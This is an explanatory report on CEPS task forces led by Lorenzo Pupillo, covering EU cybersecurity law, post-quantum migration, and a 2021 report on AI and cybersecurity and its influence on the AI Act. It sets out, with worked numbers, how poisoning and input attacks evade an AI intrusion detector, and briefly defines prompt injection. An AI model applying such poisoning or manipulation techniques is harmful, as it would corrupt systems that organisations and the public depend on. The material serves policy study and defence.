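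NIS2 is in force, but several countries have still not written it into national law, which they had to do by October 2024. In July 2026 the Commission said it was taking Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's highest court over this, according to The News International's *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules* (2026). The Netherlands was the task force's model in 2018. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have begun, and its remaining obligations, including security assessments of new products, apply from 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026).

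### The quantum task forces

Public-key encryption, which protects most internet traffic, relies on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the two large prime numbers that produce a given product. A large enough quantum computer could solve them. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems that should be hard for both kinds of computer to solve.

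Pupillo's first task force on quantum technology and cybersecurity began in March 2023. *Quantum Technologies and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) covered the adoption of quantum technology in the EU and its threat to encryption. The second task force met five times between April and November 2025 and concentrated on replacing the vulnerable encryption. It included eleven private organisations, eleven EU institutions and agencies, seven universities and think tanks, a national research agency and one civil society body.

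The group recommended that organisations list where they use cryptography, ask suppliers when quantum-safe versions will be ready, and move critical systems first. New systems, such as the EU's digital identity wallet, should be quantum-safe from the start. Engineers should also design systems for "crypto agility", so that one encryption method can easily replace another. The group disliked talk of a "Q-Day" on which all encryption fails, because the first machines will probably break only selected keys.

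The case for starting early rests on an estimate that the migration will take 10 to 15 years. Under a rule of thumb from Michele Mosca, who sat on the advisory board, data are at risk if the years they must stay secret plus the years the migration takes exceed the years until a capable quantum computer exists. For example, if a hospital starts in 2026, needs 12 years to migrate and must protect its records for 10 years, the last records under the old encryption must stay secret until 2048. If a capable machine arrives in 2040, anyone who copied those records earlier can read them.

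The estimate of ten to 15 years is based on earlier changes of security standards, and its only example is TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The EU's target dates are 2030 for high-risk uses and 2035 for medium-risk ones. Counting from 2025, migration would finish between 2035 and 2040, so only the fastest migration would meet the 2035 target, yet the task force called that date "very well chosen".

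Both could be partly right, because progress is uneven. In its September 2025 comments, CEPS cited Cloudflare figures showing that over 40% of secure web requests already used post-quantum methods. Browser makers can update millions of users at once, but a bank has to wait for its suppliers and replace hardware, which the task force thought could cost a large bank hundreds of millions of dollars.

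The task force also urged the EU to fully adopt three standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about geometric structures called lattices. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on lattice cryptography that one of its AI models had found ("AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say", The Record, December 2026). A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack does not break either standard and advised continuing the transition ("Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography", November 2026).

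## The CEPS task force on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, 2019–2021

Pupillo's main work on AI came out of a task force that CEPS launched in September 2019. The group had met four times by January 2020, according to its web page (CEPS, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*), and continued online during the pandemic until March 2021. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021) presented the task force's conclusions that May.

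Pupillo coordinated the group and was one of four rapporteurs, with Stefano Fantin of KU Leuven, Afonso Ferreira of CNRS and Carolina Polito of CEPS. By their count, the participants were 17 private organisations, eight EU institutions, two international bodies, five universities or think tanks and two civil society groups. The annex, however, lists 18 private organisations, including Microsoft, Huawei, JP Morgan and several companies that sell security software.

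The advisory board had four members: Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin; Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at Oxford; Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy; and Marc Stoecklin of IBM Research in Zurich. Bryson, Taddeo and Rickli each drafted a section of the report, as did some companies. Microsoft's team wrote the section on standards, in which it suggested voluntary standards as a "non-regulatory approach" outside sensitive uses. Many of the arguments are therefore not Pupillo's own, although the whole report carries his name.

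### The evaluation of the EU's checklist

In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which included a draft checklist to help organisations apply them. Organisations could test the checklist and comment on it between 26 June and 1 December 2019, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

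The task force published its response on 22 January 2020 as Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin (2020), *Task Force Evaluation of the HLEG Trustworthy AI Assessment List*. Pupillo and colleagues judged the items on the list by asking:

- whether they referred to existing law, such as the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR)
- whether they referred to moral principles without a basis in law
- whether they recognised that attacks on AI differ fundamentally from ordinary cyberattacks
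- whether they suited different levels of risk
- whether developers and small companies could easily measure and apply them
- whether they were likely to create obstacles for industry

These tests conflict, since a checklist that covers more kinds of attack is also harder for a small company to complete. Members also had different priorities. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, which contributed to the evaluation, said it aimed to suggest additions that would better protect human rights. It also reported "extremely positive feedback" from Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry.

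The experts issued a revised checklist in July 2020. It drew on a pilot with more than 350 participants, according to Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), so even where a change matches the task force's advice, someone else could have suggested it. In its final report, the task force set out its most basic disagreement with the experts, which was over the word "trustworthy".

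### AI as a defence and as a target

The report deals separately with using AI to protect computer systems and with protecting AI systems from attack.

On the first subject, the report describes three uses for AI: keeping a system working when it receives faulty inputs, detecting attacks, and responding to them. In one example, researchers at MIT and the University of California, San Diego trained a model to find networks that steal internet traffic by falsely claiming other people's addresses. Legitimate claims to a block of addresses lasted two years on average, compared with 50 days for hijackers' claims. The model's results still needed careful interpretation, because honest operators also make short-lived changes.

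Other evidence for the benefits of AI is weaker. The authors write that AI has "dramatically reduced" the time intruders go unnoticed, but their source is a talk by an employee of Vectra, a task force member that sells AI for detecting intruders.

The task force's report distinguishes **input attacks** on AI, which manipulate the data fed to a finished system, from **poisoning attacks**, which corrupt the data used to train it. In an invented example of an input attack, a company trains a program to spot infected computers by how many connections they make per hour. Healthy machines in the training data average 10 and infected ones 100, so the program sets its alarm halfway between, at 55. An attacker can then escape detection by limiting an infected machine to 50 connections per hour.

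Now suppose the attacker replaces a tenth of the "healthy" training records with false ones showing 200 connections. The healthy average rises to 29 and the alarm threshold to 64.5. An infected machine that makes 60 connections, which would have set off the original alarm, now passes as healthy.

The report describes research on both kinds of attack. A five-centimetre piece of white tape on a stop sign could make an image recognition system classify the sign as a green light. In a study of a system that sets drug doses, adding 8% false data changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients. Neither attack needs a bug in the code, so an ordinary software patch does not fix the problem.

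### Reliability instead of trustworthiness

The report makes 17 recommendations. The most philosophical is that technical standards should aim for AI that is "reliable" and not "trustworthy". Taddeo drafted the section behind it, and her argument runs as follows:

1. To trust a system is to give it a task without supervising how it does it.
2. Trust is justified only if one can judge how likely the system is to behave as expected.
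3. Nobody can judge this for an AI system under attack, because there are too many possible inputs to test, and good behaviour in the past does not rule out a hidden attack.
4. Standards should therefore require continued control over the system, which is what she means by reliability.

Even a tiny image has an enormous number of possible variations. If an attacker can make each pixel of a 28-by-28 black-and-white image one shade lighter or darker, or leave it alone, there are 3^784 possible versions, or about 10^374. Engineers usually deal with such numbers by testing a random sample, but this is little help against an attacker who looks for the rare version that fails.

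Taddeo recommended that companies develop models and test data in-house, use one AI system to attack another so that the second learns to resist, and run a clone of the system in a controlled setting to compare with the original.

The clone would reveal tampering that happens after deployment, but if someone had poisoned the training data, both copies would fail in the same way. A system that keeps learning would also diverge from its clone even without tampering, and somebody would have to decide which differences matter. Developing models in-house is expensive, which favours large companies.

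The dispute is also partly about the meaning of "trust". The Commission's plans for "trustworthy" AI already included human oversight and robustness, so the Commission was not asking anyone to trust AI in Taddeo's sense. Her argument is more useful as a case for constant monitoring than as an objection to the EU's vocabulary.

### Testing before deployment

The task force wanted organisations to run a "suitability test" before using an AI system. They would weigh its value, how easily someone could attack it, the damage an attack could do, what they would lose by going without it, and the alternatives. The idea came from Marcus Comiter, a Harvard researcher who spoke to the group.

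The reasoning behind the test was that many companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors without asking whether something simpler would do. The test can also lead to a compromise. A bank might let an AI system flag suspicious payments but let its staff decide whether to block them. Because the organisation has to state the system's purpose in advance, an auditor can later check whether it has started using the system for something else.

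According to a footnote, some members doubted that this was feasible and argued that requiring a test for every AI system would stifle innovation. The objection is reasonable for a spam filter but much weaker for a system that runs part of a power grid. Limiting the rule to high-risk uses would address most of this objection.

### Records and audits

Much of the argument for keeping records comes from Bryson's section. She argued that people treat AI like a person, so they expect it to learn for itself and forget that someone has to engineer it. Some developers do not even record the settings that produced their main results. Companies can also avoid oversight by comparing AI to a brain and claiming that nobody can know how their system works.

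She answered that people design neural networks, even if nobody can explain every connection inside them, and wrote that AI is "not a colleague, peer, or pet". Somebody chose the model, the training data and the test for deciding when the model was good enough, and an auditor can examine each of those choices.

The task force therefore recommended that developers keep:

- logs of who changed the system, when and why
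- secure records of where software libraries and training data came from
- the model's parameters and training procedure
- evidence of testing before release, preferably with the tests themselves

Records of where data came from would help after a poisoning attack, for example, because a developer who learns that one source was corrupt could find every model trained on it. Detailed logs of everything a system does would be compulsory only where lives are at stake, as with surgical robots, or for sensitive uses such as facial recognition for surveillance. Elsewhere, the report recommended that regulators first consider the volume of data, because the cost could put small companies at a disadvantage. Some members thought the demand for test records was disproportionate and intrusive, and worried that it might not comply with the GDPR.

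The task force also wanted organisations to be able to fully audit a model as it was when it failed, so that a court, for instance, could find out what went wrong. This is hard for systems that continue to learn, because the version that caused an accident may no longer exist a week later. The report suggests storing successive versions of such models, and giving the data to a trusted third party instead of publishing it, since attackers could use published data. Some members questioned whether full audits were feasible and what they would cost.

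Four of the 17 recommendations carry dissents. In one dissent, some members objected that software for detecting attacks on AI was too immature to rely on. All four recommendations are about protecting AI systems and would create work for the companies that build and use them. The footnotes identify the dissenters only as "some Task Force participants", so readers cannot tell whether the objections came from those companies.

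### Limits on open publication

AI researchers often publish their code and trained models. This lets others reproduce results and find mistakes, but it also lets attackers study a model and look for inputs that fool it. The task force recommended "appropriate limitations" on openness to allow time to assess the risks.

The authors compared this with the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, the subject of Pupillo's 2018 task force, in which the finder of a flaw waits for a fix before publishing. But they noted that the maker of ordinary software usually knows how to repair a reported flaw, whereas an AI weakness may be well known before anyone has a remedy, so the wait could go on indefinitely.

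No dissent appears beside this recommendation, perhaps because it requires so little. It does not specify which models should be covered, who would decide or how long a delay should last.

### How far the report deals with human control

Pupillo and colleagues treat control mainly as a matter of supervision. They describe a "half-automation problem", in which people stop paying attention to a machine that works well most of the time and are not ready when it fails. For example, a driver who has only a few seconds to take over from an automated car will probably not keep it on the road. Their design advice includes kill switches, though they say it is debatable whether these are feasible.

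The report comes closest to discussing AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in a section by the security company F-Secure. That section identifies specifying a high-level goal in terms a machine can use as one of the biggest challenges. Elsewhere, the report notes that an owner can use pay to align a manager's interests with the owner's, but that such methods hardly work on software.

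They do not discuss alignment by name, or the possibility that a system might resist correction or hide what it is doing. The omission may have been partly deliberate. A section based on Rickli's contribution warns that talk of general intelligence can divert attention from accountability, and Bryson was similarly suspicious of talk about machine consciousness. Both were concerned that companies would use speculation about future AI to avoid responsibility for the systems they were already selling.

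### The AI Act

On 21 April 2021, the day the Commission proposed the AI Act, the four rapporteurs published a CEPS commentary, *Artificial Intelligence and cybersecurity*. They welcomed the proposal, which required high-risk systems to withstand attacks, including those using poisoned data or manipulated inputs. But they said it could have set out more clearly the steps needed to make AI secure. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 covers much of what they asked for.

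| What the rapporteurs wanted | What the adopted Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Log of who changed the code, when and why | Description of relevant changes over the system's life |
| Documented origin of software libraries | Description of third-party tools and pre-trained systems used |
| Documented origin of training data | Information on where the data came from |
| Records of testing | Dated and signed test reports |
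| Full audit at the point of failure | Automatic event logs, and an investigation after a serious incident |

Lawmakers did not necessarily follow the rapporteurs' advice. An annex to the Commission's original proposal already required information on the origin of the data, as well as signed test reports, so part of the criticism was unnecessary. The rapporteurs had a better case on software libraries and on audits after a failure, where the Act still requires less than they wanted.

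Before adopting the Act, lawmakers extended the cybersecurity article to also cover tampering with pre-trained components and attacks that extract confidential information. They also added rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including misuse for cyberattacks.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It can demand access to a model, fine its provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the market. The 2024 text set the same date for the obligations on most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems and August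 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The report's predictions, seen from 2026

Pupillo and colleagues expected AI to find undiscovered software flaws and help attackers exploit them. This has happened on a large scale. Świeboda (2026), in *Preparedness can't wait*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, writes that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos helped the company find thousands of serious flaws, one of them 27 years old. The Commission's action plan cites research by the UK AI Security Institute showing that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete alone has been doubling over months, not years.

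The task force declined to predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more. That caution still looks sensible, since both can use the same model to find a flaw, whether to exploit it or fix it, and much depends on who uses it first.

They were less successful in predicting who would control the technology. In 2021 they worried that cheap computers and open publication would give everyone access to powerful tools. By July 2026 the Commission was more immediately concerned that Europeans could not get them. Only a few models, mostly from outside the EU, had the most advanced abilities, and their providers decided who could use them, often without explaining how they chose. The fear of open publication may still prove justified, because the Commission expects open models to narrow the gap and criminals to benefit.

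The action plan responds with three main measures on access and testing:

- guidance on how providers should give European organisations access, due by the end of 2026, with plans for what to do if a provider or foreign government withdraws it
- a secure platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can test AI on simulated systems, also due by the end of 2026
- an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, planned for 2027

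The task force's emphasis on testing and independent scrutiny has therefore lasted better than its advice to develop models in-house, which is unrealistic for a hospital or bank that needs the most advanced AI. But the 2021 report focused on tests by the organisations that build or deploy a particular system. The Commission now also wants outside experts to examine general-purpose models before their release, because a single model can be used in thousands of products.

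The task force also underestimated language models. Its report discussed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as a source of fake text, but not as a forerunner of systems that could write software or carry out an attack. It also didn't describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI system to read and follow.

### Pupillo's place in CEPS's work on AI

Others at CEPS have worked on AI more broadly. Andrea Renda, who spoke to Pupillo's task force, wrote the 2019 report of an earlier CEPS task force on AI ethics and governance. He also belonged to the expert group whose checklist Pupillo's task force evaluated. CEPS's more recent work includes a 2026 task force on the EU's Apply AI Strategy, a subject outside Pupillo's title. The strategy promotes the use of AI in industry and the public sector.

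Few public statements by Pupillo about AI are readily available from 2025 or 2026, so the 2021 report and commentary remain the best guide to his views. The CEPS notice for the 2025 summit he hosted covers cyber resilience and geopolitical tension but does not give his opinion of AI.
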